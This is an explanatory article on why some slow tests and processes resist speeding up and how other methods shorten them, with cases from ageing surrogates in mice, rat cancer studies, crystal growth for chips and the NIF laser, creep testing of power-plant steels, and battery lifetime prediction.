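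Researchers have proposed 12 candidate indicators, including proteins in fat, muscle, liver and brain that change in many kinds of long-lived mice. In most of the experiments, mice received a drug or a restricted diet from four months of age and were examined at 12 months. Each group needed only 10 to 20 mice of each sex. A full lifespan study takes three to four years and costs $100,000 to $300,000. The researchers think a test based on these indicators could be about four times as fast at a twentieth of the cost.

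The candidates still need a lot of checking. Most of the published work comes from one laboratory group using one stock of mice. Rapamycin does not raise one of the proteins, UCP1, in white fat, so a screen based on that measurement alone would have rejected the most successful drug in the field.

Combining many measurements might be safer. Badenoch and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination of normal from slow-aging mice by plasma metabolomic and proteomic features*, trained a machine-learning model on blood from 12-month-old male mice. The treated mice had received one of four drugs or a restricted diet, all of which lengthen males' lives. The team left each of the five treatments out of training in turn, and each time the model predicted longer lives for mice given that treatment than for controls. *Multi-tissue metabolomic signatures of five longevity interventions converge on ergothioneine*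 (2026) extends the approach to seven tissues. Its models distinguished a treatment left out of training from no treatment in 33 of 35 comparisons.

### Testing a surrogate against the slow outcome

Both experiments compared effective treatments with no treatment. The models might therefore have learned to recognise signs that a mouse is on a drug or eating less, rather than signs that it will live longer. One result suggests this. When Badenoch's team applied models trained on males to females, the models predicted longer lives for females on canagliflozin or 17α-estradiol, a weak relative of the hormone oestrogen. Neither drug lengthens the lives of females, but the females shared some of the males' chemical changes.

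A surrogate measure can fail even if it predicts lifespan well among untreated animals, because a drug may change the measurement without affecting whatever determines survival. Cardiologists learned this from treating heart-attack survivors. Those with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

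No comparable test of epigenetic clocks has yet been done in people. In CALERIE, a two-year American trial, healthy adults ate less than usual. An estimate from one clock, DunedinPACE, was that their ageing had slowed by 2 to 3%, but two other widely used clocks showed no significant change. Too few participants have died to show which clock was right. A quick measure can also take a long time to build. DunedinPACE's developers trained it on 20 years of health records from people born in Dunedin, New Zealand.

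To validate a surrogate, researchers need a set of treatments with known effects on the slow outcome, including some that failed. They can then check whether the treatments that improve the surrogate are the ones that lengthen life. The ITP has published dozens of failures as well as its successes, and has stored tissue from 22-month-old mice since its 2015 cohort. Researchers could test a new surrogate on those samples without waiting for another generation of mice, if the surrogate works at that age. No such set exists for humans, because nobody has yet shown that any drug slows human ageing.

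As a first step in people, Austad and colleagues suggest taking blood from several hundred healthy adults aged about 55 or 60, repeating the measurements ten years later, and looking for substances in the first samples that predicted who aged fastest. More laboratories could measure more substances, but the study would still take ten years. It would also show only which substances predict ageing, so drug trials would have to follow. In dogs, long-term follow-up has already begun. The Dog Aging Project, which also runs TRIAD, has data on more than 50,000 pets and blood samples from some of them. Texas A&M Stories' *Dog Aging Project expands search for clues to healthier aging* (2026) reports new federal funding to follow tens of thousands of dogs.

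An imperfect surrogate can still help researchers choose which drugs to put through the lifespan test. Suppose 15 of 100 candidates work, and a quick screen passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. About 39 drugs pass, of which 13 or 14 work, so the success rate in the lifespan test more than doubles, from 15% to about 35%. Each answer still takes just as long to arrive, unless researchers trust the surrogate enough to use it instead of the lifespan test.

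### The two-year cancer study in rats

Drug developers face a similar wait when they test whether a medicine causes cancer. Regulators have long expected such tests for most drugs that patients will take for six months or more. In the usual study, rats receive the drug for two years, most of their natural lives, and pathologists then examine their tissues for tumours. Each dose group typically contains at least 50 rats of each sex.

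A shorter study with more rats would be a poor substitute because most tumours appear late. The US National Toxicology Program's standard statistical method assumes that the share of animals with tumours grows with about the cube of age. On that assumption, a one-year study would need eight times as many rats as a two-year study to produce the same number of tumours, and it could still miss a drug that causes cancer only after long exposure.

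Since the late 1990s, developers have had a faster option for the second species, normally the mouse. They can use mice that carry an added human cancer gene and develop tumours within about six months. In 2022 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on testing standards, revised its guideline to let companies argue that a two-year rat study would add nothing useful. A company must base this argument on what the drug's target does in the body, whether the drug damages DNA, alters hormones or suppresses the immune system, and whether six-month rat studies show early tissue changes that can lead to cancer. If this evidence leaves the cancer risk uncertain, the company still has to run the two-year study. It usually needs the mouse study either way.

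Decades of completed rat studies made this change possible. In 2011, Frank Sistare and colleagues reviewed the results for 182 drugs. When a drug had shown no DNA damage, hormonal effects or warning signs in the shorter rat studies, the two-year study found no drug-related tumours 82% of the time. The remaining 18% are a reason for caution, although some drugs cause tumours in rats through mechanisms that do not operate in people. Regulators then asked companies to predict the results of new rat studies, and used those predictions to help decide when a two-year study was unnecessary.

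Skipping the rat study saves hundreds of animals and a good deal of money, but it may not bring the drug to patients any sooner. Companies usually run it alongside their large clinical trials and need the results only when they apply for approval.

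## Growing crystals

A large crystal takes time to grow because atoms have to reach its surface and settle into the right places, and the heat they release has to escape. Growth happens only at the surface, so nobody can grow the middle and the end of a crystal at the same time. Forcing a crystal to grow faster usually causes defects. But researchers have eliminated some waits that once seemed fixed, either by growing the crystal differently or by finding that they didn't need it.

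### Pulling silicon from a melt

Manufacturers grow most silicon for chips by the Czochralski process, which *Inverse response behaviour in the bright ring radius measurement* (2021) describes. They melt silicon in a crucible, dip a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull it upwards. Silicon freezes onto the bottom of the seed, first as a thin neck and then as a cylinder. They try to keep the growth rate and diameter constant, because variations cause defects.

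The escape of heat sets an upper limit on the pulling speed. If the crystal grows at speed v and has density ρ, a mass ρv freezes onto each square metre of its lower face every second. Freezing releases the latent heat L per kilogram, or ρLv watts per square metre. This heat leaves by conduction up the crystal, at a rate of k·(dT/dz), where k is the crystal's thermal conductivity and dT/dz is how steeply the temperature falls with height just above the freezing surface. Heat arriving from the melt has to leave the same way, so growth is fastest when the melt supplies none. Setting the two rates equal gives

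v_max = (k/ρL) · (dT/dz)

Near its melting point, silicon has a thermal conductivity k of roughly 22 watts per metre per kelvin, a density ρ of 2,300 kilograms per cubic metre and a latent heat L of 1.8 million joules per kilogram. These values limit growth to about 1 mm a minute if the temperature in the crystal falls by 30 kelvin per centimetre, and 3.2 mm a minute if it falls by 100. Large ingots usually grow at about 0.5 to 1.5 mm a minute, with the faster ones grown in furnaces that have extra cooling around the crystal. Too steep a temperature drop strains the crystal, and thick crystals are harder to cool than thin ones.

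Growth can go wrong before it reaches the heat limit. *Considerations on the limitations of the growth rate* (Friedrich, Jung and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that twisting limits how fast silicon crystals for solar cells can be pulled. In the paper's simulations, twisting coincided with melt beside the crystal being colder than its freezing point. Zinc oxide is even harder to pull. According to *The growth of ZnO crystals from the melt* (2007), it conducts heat poorly when hot and may also be too opaque for heat to escape as radiation. This combination often makes crystals grow in a spiral.

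The time needed to grow a crystal is its length divided by its growth rate. At 1 mm a minute, a two-metre silicon ingot takes about 33 hours. A second furnace would produce a second ingot in the same time but would not finish the first one sooner. Ten furnaces could help a customer who only wants wafers, since each could grow 20 cm in a little over three hours. If melting the silicon, starting the crystal and cooling it took another 20 hours in either case, ten furnaces would cut the wait from 53 hours to 23, making delivery only 2.3 times as fast.

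The limit on pulling speed depends on the crystal's shape. In horizontal ribbon growth, the grower pulls a thin sheet of silicon sideways off the top of the melt, and heat leaves through the sheet's broad upper surface instead of along its length. This allows much faster pulling, though the sheet gets thinner as the speed rises. Experimenters still found a maximum speed, which *Weak Stefan Formulation for Bulk Crystal Growth with Non-smooth Interfaces* (2021) explains with a model of heat conduction alone.

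### Silicon carbide and gallium nitride

Some materials cannot be pulled from a melt in an ordinary furnace. Silicon carbide, a semiconductor used in power electronics, has no liquid form with equal parts silicon and carbon at atmospheric pressure, according to Mitsubishi Electric's *Growth technology of SiC bulk single crystals*. Manufacturers instead heat silicon carbide powder to 2,000–2,500 °C, and the vapour crystallises on a slightly cooler seed. *SiC Semiconductor Crystal Growth* gives a typical growth rate of 0.2 to 0.5 mm an hour, over a hundred times slower than silicon.

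Gallium nitride, used in lasers and fast chargers, breaks down before it melts unless the pressure is enormous. One way to grow it is to dissolve it in hot ammonia at more than a thousand atmospheres and let it crystallise on seed crystals. The crystals typically grow about 0.1 mm a day.

| Material | Method | Typical rate | Length | Growth time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Pulling from a melt | 1 mm a minute | 2 m | 33 hours |
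| Silicon carbide | Vapour | 0.2–0.5 mm an hour | 20 mm | 40–100 hours |
| Gallium nitride | Solution in ammonia | 0.1 mm a day | 5 mm | 50 days |

One pressure vessel can hold many gallium nitride seeds, but they all take the same 50 days to grow. Growing gallium nitride from vapour is more than 20 times as fast, at 0.1 mm an hour or more, but thick crystals grown this way tend to crack and usually contain more defects.

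Silicon carbide growers are also finding faster methods. *Characteristics of the Discoloration Switching Phenomenon of 4H-SiC Single Crystals* describes a 30-hour run that averaged about 1.4 mm an hour, which implies a crystal some 42 mm long. In *Growths of SiC Single Crystals Using the Physical Vapor Transport Method*, Sun, Park and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual powder with lumps up to about 5 cm across. Their simulations showed a steeper temperature gradient, which drives vapour towards the seed faster. Crystal quality was good at high growth rates when the lumps stood upright. But the runs lasted four hours and used seeds 5 cm wide, while commercial crystals are about 15 cm wide.

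More furnaces would help with this kind of development. Sun and colleagues note that growers can hardly observe what happens inside the sealed crucible, so they find good settings by trial and error. With ten furnaces, they can try ten settings at once. Extra furnaces help less with a method that Mitsubishi Electric describes for removing defects, because each growth has to wait for the one before. The grower cuts a seed from a finished crystal, grows a new crystal at right angles to the old direction, and repeats. This can reduce certain defects by a factor of 10 to 100.

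### The crystals for the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a fusion laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, needed 576 crystal plates, three for each of its 192 beams (Campbell, Hawley-Fedder and colleagues, 2004, *NIF Optical Materials and Fabrication Technologies*). Each plate is about 40 cm square. In each beam, one plate is part of an optical switch, and the other two convert the light from infrared to ultraviolet. The switch plate and one converter plate are potassium dihydrogen phosphate (KDP), a salt that crystallises from water. The other converter plate is DKDP, in which deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, replaces most of the ordinary hydrogen.

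Traditional methods grow crystals at about 1 mm a day and take one to two years to produce one of the size NIF needed, according to Laser Focus World's *Fusion research improves optics manufacturing*. Stolz (2007), in *The National Ignition Facility*, reports that crystals large enough to yield several plates take up to three years.

Impurities were the main cause of the delay. Crystals grow from a supersaturated solution, which contains more salt than it can hold at equilibrium. At the low supersaturations growers used, impurities stuck to the crystal's vertical sides and almost stopped them growing. Only the pyramid on top grew, so the crystal could get taller but not wider. The grower therefore first had to produce a seed as wide as the finished crystal. A slight increase in supersaturation made matters worse, because the sides began to grow and developed defects.

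The answer was to raise it much further and use purer salt. Natalia Zaitseva, a Russian chemist, joined Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 1993 to lead this work (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Natalia Zaitseva*). In *Rapid Growth of Large-Scale (40-55 cm) KDP Crystals* (1997), Zaitseva, De Yoreo and colleagues started from a seed of about one cubic centimetre and let the crystal grow in every direction. They first filtered and overheated the solution to destroy any stray crystals, then kept it moving by turning the growing crystal one way and then the other.

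This worked because a new crystal has to reach a minimum size before it can keep growing, so a clean solution can stay supersaturated for weeks. *Producing KDP and DKDP Crystals for the NIF Laser* (Burnham, Robey and colleagues, 1999) reports that KDP solutions remained stable at supersaturations of 35% or more, while growth of 10 to 20 mm a day needed only 3 to 20%.

Zaitseva and colleagues grew one crystal to about 45 cm in each direction in 30 days. They cut two switch plates from another crystal, and both met NIF's requirements for optical distortion and resistance to laser damage. The boundaries between the top and side regions had only a small effect on the plates, though growers had long expected them to spoil such plates. Many of the other large crystals had pockets of solution trapped inside, which Burnham and colleagues traced to uneven flow. Where the moving solution ran short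 of salt, the tips of tiny ridges grew faster than the gaps between them and closed over the liquid. Stirring harder raised the safe growth rate by 20 to 40%.

By 1999, KDP grown by the fast method met all of NIF's performance specifications, helped by several days of heat treatment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Seven Wonders of NIF* gives the new growth time as two months. Runs could still fail, because one stray crystal landing on the main crystal would ruin it.

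Burnham and colleagues' figures imply that NIF's KDP plates required about 50 large crystals. With the old method, 50 tanks would have taken about two years to grow them. With the new method, ignoring failures, five tanks could have grown all 50 in ten batches over 20 months, and 50 tanks could have grown them in two months.

The DKDP plates were harder to grow quickly because they have to survive intense ultraviolet light, and in 1999 the fast method had not produced full-size crystals that did so reliably. Heat treatment was not an option because DKDP decomposes or recrystallises at the temperatures required. Stolz reports that NIF used conventionally grown DKDP, and GoPhotonics' *LLNL's National Ignition Facility Achieves Fusion Ignition Milestone with G&H Crystals* still gives a growth time of up to two years. Since every beam needs a DKDP plate, growing KDP faster saved tanks and money,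 but a complete set of crystals still took two years.

That wait may also be getting shorter. Zhang (2020), in *Scientists rapidly grow a long-seed DKDP crystal*, reports that a team in Shanghai used a long seed to grow a DKDP crystal in just over three months, and cut plates from it that avoided the troublesome boundary. But Sui, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Research Progress and Countermeasure on Structural‐Functional Correlation and Damage of DKDP Crystal*, still list such boundaries among the problems that limit the use of rapidly grown crystals in fusion lasers.

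### Protein crystals

Biologists grow protein crystals to work out the arrangement of a protein's atoms from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. They spend part of the wait searching for conditions in which the protein will crystallise at all. A common method is to mix a tiny drop of protein solution with salts or polymers and let water slowly evaporate from it. Robots set up hundreds of drops with different recipes.

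This search runs well in parallel. If each recipe has a 1 in 500 chance of working, independently of the others, a tray of 96 recipes has a 17% chance of producing a crystal, and sixteen trays have a 95% chance. Some proteins, however, do not crystallize with any recipe.

Growth cannot be divided in this way. The first speck of crystal appears partly by chance, so more drops can bring it sooner, but it may then take days, weeks or months to grow large enough to use. The first crystals are often poor, and the team uses them to choose the next set of recipes. If each round takes two weeks and the team needs three, it will wait six weeks however many robots it has. Small pieces of an earlier crystal can serve as seeds, which saves the wait for the first speck.

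The search took far longer for some large molecules. Ada Yonath and colleagues obtained the first crystals of ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, around 1980. Researchers published the first detailed structures in 2000, after years of improving the crystals and the methods for studying them.

Cryo-electron microscopy made crystals unnecessary for many such projects. Researchers freeze a thin film of protein solution so fast that ice crystals cannot form, then photograph hundreds of thousands of separate molecules lying at different angles. Software sorts the images and combines them into a three-dimensional map. Better electron detectors made these maps much sharper from about 2013. Membrane proteins are hard to crystallise, but that year a team used the method to determine the structure of TRPV1, a heat-sensing membrane protein. Teams still have to find conditions that keep the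 protein intact during freezing, but much of the remaining delay is the wait for a microscope, which more microscopes can shorten.

A team that needs only the general shape of a protein may be able to predict it instead of growing a crystal. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, often within minutes or hours, and by 2022 its public database held more than 200 million predictions. But DeepMind had to train AlphaFold 2 on structures that biologists had determined over several decades, mostly by growing crystals.

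Crystals are still useful when fine detail matters. Drug developers soak hundreds of crystals of one protein in different small molecules to see which ones bind and where. Small proteins give faint images in an electron microscope, so crystals often show their structure better. Researchers who use neutrons to locate hydrogen atoms need unusually large crystals, which can take months to grow. Predictions can suggest how a drug binds, but developers will usually want to check them by experiment before working on the drug for years.

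### Fixed for a method or fixed for a goal

These cases show that even when a method takes a fixed time, another method can sometimes reach the same goal sooner. Growing a large KDP crystal from the top only took two years, and adding tanks could not shorten that. But the laser's designers needed a plate of a certain size and quality, which a different method could provide in two months. Biologists who wanted a structure sometimes did not need a crystal. Even laser builders might eventually avoid large crystals, since NIST describes early work on replacing them with stacks of tiny ones that grow easily and cheaply.

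After charting a programme with existing methods, a planner should therefore ask what the team needs from each long step, and whether another method could supply it sooner. The estimate should include the time needed to develop that method. Zaitseva arrived at Livermore in 1993, and the best full-size KDP crystal of the early work was finished in late 1998, so developing the faster method took longer than growing a single crystal by the old method.

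Comparing current growth rates with the physical limit helps show where a faster method is likely. Silicon growers already work fairly close to the heat limit for their furnaces, so large gains would require better cooling or a different crystal shape. KDP growers in the 1980s were far from such a limit, growing crystals at about 1 mm a day. Zaitseva and colleagues later reached 60 to 70 mm a day in small tanks before defects and cracks prevented faster growth.

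## Long-term tests of materials and batteries

Engineers who want to know whether a steam pipe will hold for thirty years have to study the slow change itself, whereas crystal growers could switch to a faster method because they only wanted the finished crystal. Engineers usually speed up the change with heat, heavier loads or faster cycling, then calculate how long it would take in normal use. These accelerated tests have cut waits of decades to months, but some have given overly optimistic answers.

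### How hot metal creeps

Creep, the slow stretching of metal under load, becomes a problem at about half a material's melting point, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020). To measure it, a laboratory hangs a weight from a heated metal bar and records the bar's length until it breaks. The stretching typically slows to a minimum rate and then speeds up until the break.

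Steel stretches when dislocations, line-shaped faults in the arrangement of its atoms, move through it. Fine particles of carbide and nitride strengthen the steel by obstructing them. But at high temperatures atoms keep diffusing, so large particles grow by taking atoms from small ones. *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (Sawada, 2026) describes how new compounds can also form and use up the strengthening particles.

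These changes can erase a large advantage seen in short tests. Sawada compares two versions of a steel with 2.25% chromium, one that started with a hard structure called martensite and one that started with a softer structure. At 550 °C, the martensitic version was far stronger in short tests but no stronger in long ones, because by then both had turned into the same soft form of iron.

Since the damage accumulates, testing more bars barely shortens the wait. Researchers can shorten it somewhat by predicting when a bar will break from its minimum stretching rate, which it reaches earlier. In 403 tests of one steel reported in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe* (Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues, 2025), this rate predicted the time to rupture with a typical error of about 25%. But the bar still has to reach its minimum rate, which takes longer at the low stresses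 that matter most.

### Why engineers ask for 100,000 hours

The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which many countries use, limits the stress that designers may put on hot parts. According to Kimura (2024), in *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel*, the limit for parts outside nuclear plants is the lowest of three values:

- the average stress that stretches the metal by 0.01% per 1,000 hours
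- 67% of the average stress that breaks it after 100,000 hours (at temperatures below 815 °C)
- 80% of the minimum stress that breaks it after 100,000 hours

A hundred thousand hours is 11.4 years. Power plants run longer than that, but the margins in the code mean parts should last well beyond 100,000 hours.

Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) runs one of the longest series of creep tests. It began in 1966, when Japan was building power plants to foreign designs and had too little data on its own steels. The *Catalog of NIMS creep data sheets* (2020) covers 63 steels and alloys and includes specimens that broke after more than 300,000 hours, or 34 years. The institute first installed more than a thousand creep machines in Tokyo and now has 500 in Tsukuba. NIMS (2024) reports that one test has run for over 40 years and that about 12,000 broken specimens remain available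 for study.

The machines have to be very steady, because at 600 °C an error of 1.5 °C changes the life of a typical specimen by about 10%. NIMS keeps temperatures within 1.5 °C, and an emergency generator has taken over during four power failures.

Many machines are necessary because batches of steel that meet the same specification can differ about tenfold in how long they last. Kimura and colleagues therefore tested eleven batches of one steel. More laboratories can test more batches at once, which gives a better estimate of the weakest steel a customer might receive but does not shorten the tests.

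### Trading temperature for time

The most common way to shorten a creep test is to raise the temperature and keep the stress the same. The Larson–Miller relation converts the resulting time to rupture into an estimate for a lower temperature:

P = T(20 + log₁₀ t)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the time to rupture in hours. The relation assumes that P depends only on stress, so tests at the same stress should give the same P at every temperature.

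The formula comes from the usual rule for processes that depend on atoms jumping over an energy barrier. If Q is the height of the barrier and R is the gas constant, the time to rupture is t = B·exp(Q/RT). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

T(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ B) = Q/(2.3R)

If B is the same at every stress and Q depends only on stress, the right-hand side is constant for a given stress. Setting −log₁₀ B to 20, a typical value for steels, gives the Larson–Miller relation.

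For 100,000 hours at 600 °C, T is 873 and log₁₀ t is 5, so P is about 21,830. Solving for t at higher temperatures gives the length of an equivalent test.

| Test temperature | Time equivalent to 100,000 hours at 600 °C |
|---|---|
| 600 °C | 100,000 hours (11.4 years) |
| 650 °C | 4,400 hours (6 months) |
| 700 °C | 270 hours (11 days) |

An extra 100 °C thus makes the test about 370 times as fast, a far greater speedup than extra machines could provide. But the result depends heavily on the constant. When Kimura and colleagues fitted it to their data, they got about 31 for tests at high stress and 20.5 at low stress. If a specimen breaks after 1,100 hours at 650 °C, a constant of 31 implies a life of about 100,000 hours at 600 °C, whereas 20.5 implies about 24,000.

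### Chromium steels that were weaker than expected

Steels with 9 to 12% chromium let power plants use hotter steam and burn less fuel. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee developed one of them, Grade 91, in the 1970s. A committee that pools European creep data rated its creep strength in 1995. Cipolla and Gabrel report in *New Creep Rupture Assessment of Grade 91* that only 11 of the 1,505 specimens broken by then had lasted more than 50,000 hours. By 2005 the number had risen to 32, and these specimens broke sooner than the 1995 curves had predicted.

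| Assessment of Grade 91 | Stress that breaks it in 100,000 hours at 600 °C |
|---|---|
| European committee, 1995 | 94 MPa |
| 2005 data, average of two other formulas | 85 MPa |
| 2005 data, Larson–Miller | 94 MPa |
| Kimura and colleagues, 2025, all data together | 83–87 MPa |
| Kimura and colleagues, 2025, low-stress data separately | 78 MPa |

A difference of 16 MPa has a large effect on lifetime. By the low-stress formula that Kimura and colleagues fitted, a specimen under 94 MPa would last about 41,000 hours instead of 100,000. Design-code margins keep real pipes below that stress, but a lower rating reduces the margin.

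Cipolla and Gabrel call the Larson–Miller result a dangerous overestimate. It was too high because the metal weakens differently at low stress. Above about half the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, its martensite softens uniformly. Below that level, it softens first along old grain boundaries, where deformation can concentrate. Quick tests at a given temperature need high stresses, so they measure uniform softening, but pipes in service operate at low stresses. Extending the high-stress curve of Kimura and colleagues down to 78 MPa would predict a life of about 300,000 hours at 600 °C, three times too long.

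*A Critical Analysis of the Conventionally Employed Creep Lifing Methods* found a similar problem with another NIMS steel. The Larson–Miller relation, fitted to tests shorter than 5,000 hours, matched the longer tests reasonably well at lower temperatures but not at higher ones.

In June 2004, steam leaked from a hot pipe at a Japanese power plant. According to Kimura, investigators concluded that the pipe's high-chromium steel was weaker than designers had assumed. Japan lowered the allowable stress for one group of these steels in 2005 and for Grades 91 and 92 in 2007. The work continues, and *Revision of Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation of Base Metal* describes a reassessment of the Grade 91 values that Japan set in 2015.

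More machines could hardly have revealed the error sooner, because laboratories in 1995 lacked specimens that had been under test for long enough. They were already running many tests in parallel. The European data from 2005 add up to 17.9 million hours of testing, or about 2,000 years on a single machine, and the longest test had run for nearly 16 years. Completing that much testing in 16 years would take about 130 machines running continuously.

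More durable materials can take longer to test. NIMS's *Over 10-Fold Increase in Creep Life of Heat-Resistant Steel* (2024) reports tests of 3D-printed Grade 91 steel at 650 °C and 100 MPa. Conventional specimens broke after 400 to 800 hours, while printed ones were still intact after 10,000. The printed steel lacks the usual martensite, so engineers cannot assume that it will weaken in the same way as conventional Grade 91.

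### Twelve years to approve Alloy 617

Designers of high-temperature reactors can use only materials that the nuclear part of the ASME code lists for such temperatures. For decades the code listed five. A sixth, the nickel alloy Alloy 617, was added in autumn 2019 for use at up to 950 °C. The project to get it approved took 12 years and cost the U.S. Department of Energy $15 million, according to the department's *New Alloy Material Approved for Use in High-Temperature Nuclear Plants* (2020). The alloy was much older than the project. Idaho National Laboratory's *Updated Draft ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Case* mentions a proposal for it from the early 1990s, which its backers withdrew before ASME acted.

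Part of the delay was physical. Idaho National Laboratory explains that ASME lets researchers extrapolate creep data to three times the length of the tests, so qualifying an alloy for 100,000 hours takes about 33,000 hours of testing, or 3.8 years. The team also had to test several batches and study the effects of repeated changes in load and temperature.

Voting took another three years. The proposal had to pass a working group, a subgroup and a full committee, whose volunteer members meet four times a year. Nobody had taken a new high-temperature material through the process since the 1990s, and Richard Wright, who managed the project, called reviving it a big challenge.

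The longest required creep test and the voting together took 6.8 of the 12 years. If everything else had taken no time, the project would have been about 1.8 times as fast. Cutting the voting to six months as well would have raised this to 2.8 times. More creep machines could have saved some of the remaining 5.2 years, but only where tests were waiting for a free machine.

Most published creep tests of the alloy were much shorter than ASME requires. *Use of the Wilshire Equations to Correlate and Extrapolate Creep Data* collected 420 results, 386 of them from tests shorter than 10,000 hours. The longest test lasted 43,706 hours.

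### Neutron damage

Neutrons also damage metals inside a reactor by knocking atoms out of place. Engineers measure the dose in displacements per atom, or dpa. At 100 dpa, the average atom has been displaced 100 times. Most atoms settle back into an orderly position, but the remaining defects can make the metal swell or become brittle.

The fastest test reactors give steel roughly 20 displacements per atom (dpa) a year, while the most exposed steel parts of an ordinary power reactor receive one or two. Some fast reactor designs need fuel cladding that can withstand 200 dpa, a dose that would take about ten years to reach in these test reactors. Reaching it sooner would require a stronger neutron source.

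Ion beams are much faster. An accelerator that fires iron ions into steel can damage it at 0.001 dpa a second and reach 200 dpa in 2.3 days. The specimens also have little or no radioactivity afterwards, so researchers can examine them immediately in an ordinary laboratory.

In 2014, Gary Was and colleagues compared ion damage with the damage in a steel part that had received 155 dpa in a fast reactor over several years, at an average of 443 °C. The team implanted a little helium in steel from the same batch and bombarded it with iron ions to 188 dpa at 460 °C. The resulting voids, defects and particles closely resembled those in the reactor part. Because the ions did their damage faster, defects had less time to move around and disappear before new ones formed, and the higher temperature compensated for this. The team could check its choice of conditions against a part that had already spent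 years in a reactor, but no such part exists for a new alloy.

The beam also reaches only a micrometre or two into the metal, which is deep enough for study under an electron microscope but too shallow to make a bar that engineers can pull until it breaks. Neutrons turn some atoms into other elements and produce helium. Ion beams do not, though researchers can add helium separately. Fusion neutrons produce far more helium for a given amount of damage than fission neutrons do, so even fission test reactors are a poor guide for fusion. A facility designed to supply neutrons like those from fusion is under construction near Granada in Spain.

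### A billion load cycles overnight

Repeated loads can break metal even when each one is too small to do visible harm. An engine shaft turning 3,000 times a minute completes a billion cycles in less than eight months of continuous running. A testing machine working at 100 cycles a second takes 116 days to complete a billion cycles and more than three years to complete ten billion.

Ultrasonic machines shake a specimen 20,000 times a second. Engineers cut the specimen to a length at which it naturally vibrates at that frequency, so a small vibration at one end produces large stresses in the middle. A billion cycles take about 14 hours, and ten billion take under six days.

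Such long tests are useful because some metals that survive ten million cycles break later. In strong steels, early cracks usually start at the surface, whereas very late ones often start at tiny impurities inside. A test that stops at ten million cycles would miss these late cracks. *Catalogue of NIMS fatigue data sheets* reports that after 1996 NIMS extended the limit in its basic fatigue tests from ten million cycles to ten billion.

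Vibration heats the specimen, so engineers often cool it with air or run the machine in short bursts. If the machine rests half the time, the billion cycles take 28 hours instead of 14. Some soft steels resist deformation better when the load changes quickly, which can make them look stronger than they would be in use. A part in seawater may crack because it rusts between loads. A 14-hour test gives rust almost no time to form, so it would be little help in predicting how long that part will last.

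### Predicting how many cycles a battery will survive

Lithium-ion batteries lose capacity when people use them and when they sit on a shelf. Engineers call these losses cycling ageing and calendar ageing. Engineers often treat a battery as worn out when its capacity has fallen to 80% of its original value.

Battery cycling tests are fairly easy to speed up. A battery that is fully cycled once a day takes more than eight years to reach 3,000 cycles, but a laboratory can run eight cycles a day and finish in just over a year. Going much faster is risky because fast charging can deposit metallic lithium inside the cell, damage that may not occur in gentler use.

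Researchers have also learned to predict how long a battery will last from its first cycles. In 2019, Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues cycled 124 commercial cells to the end of their lives, using 72 different ways of fast charging. The cells lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. The team recorded how much charge each cell delivered at each voltage, subtracted the curve for cycle 10 from the curve for cycle 100, and measured how much the difference varied across voltages. Cells with more variation failed sooner. The best model used this and other early measurements, taken before most cells had begun to lose capacity, and predicted cycle life with an average error of 9.1%.

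Attia and colleagues then used early prediction to search 224 ways of charging the same type of cell to 80% in ten minutes for a better one. In each round, an algorithm chose which to test, the team ran the cells for 100 cycles, and a model predicted their lifetimes. The algorithm then used those predictions to choose the next batch. With 48 test channels, the search took 16 days. The team estimated that testing every option to failure would have taken over 500 days.

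Most of that saving could also have come from more equipment. The following rough calculation assumes three cells for each charging method, an hour per cycle and a typical life of 1,000 cycles.

| Approach | 48 channels | 672 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Test every method to failure | 560 days | 40 days |
| Test every method for 100 cycles | 56 days | 4 days |
| Let an algorithm choose what to test for 100 cycles | 16 days | – |

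With 672 channels, the team could test everything at once and would not need the algorithm. Early prediction would still make the search ten times as fast, because it shortens each test.

A model may not work for cells unlike those it was trained on. Severson's team studied one type of cell, and their model needed data from cells that had already been cycled to failure. Later researchers have tried to reuse old results for new designs. In 2025, Han Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict how much longer one cell would last than another, which helped it to learn from cells that had aged under different conditions. In 2026, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues published a method called Discovery Learning in *Nature*. They trained it on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 large pouch cells. Using early measurements from only some of the new designs, it predicted average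 cycle life with an error of 7.2%. The team estimated that the method would save 98% of the time manufacturers normally spend on such tests.

The way laboratories cycle batteries can also skew the results. Alexis Geslin and colleagues spent two years testing 92 commercial cells, some with a constant current and others with the changing currents of a car in traffic. At the same average current, the cells tested with realistic driving currents lasted up to 38% longer. Even a model that perfectly predicted the constant-current results would underestimate how long those cells last in a car.

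### Batteries that age on the shelf

Calendar ageing is harder to speed up because an idle battery has no charge cycles that a laboratory could run more often. The main cause is usually a film that slowly grows on the negative electrode and uses up lithium. Researchers can make it grow faster with heat. For a reaction with a typical energy barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, 15 years at 25 °C correspond to about 4.4 years at 45 °C or two years at 60 °C. At still higher temperatures, other reactions may take over, as they do in steel.

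Precise measurements might shorten the wait further. As the film thickens, it slows its own growth, so the loss of capacity often rises with the square root of time. Under this rule, a battery that loses 20% of its capacity in 15 years would lose 5% in the first 11 months and 1% in the first two weeks. A laboratory with good enough instruments could measure the 1% loss and calculate the rest, but it would be extrapolating to a period 400 times as long. Testing more cells would make the measurement more precise, but it would not show whether the battery will still follow the square-root rule in year ten.

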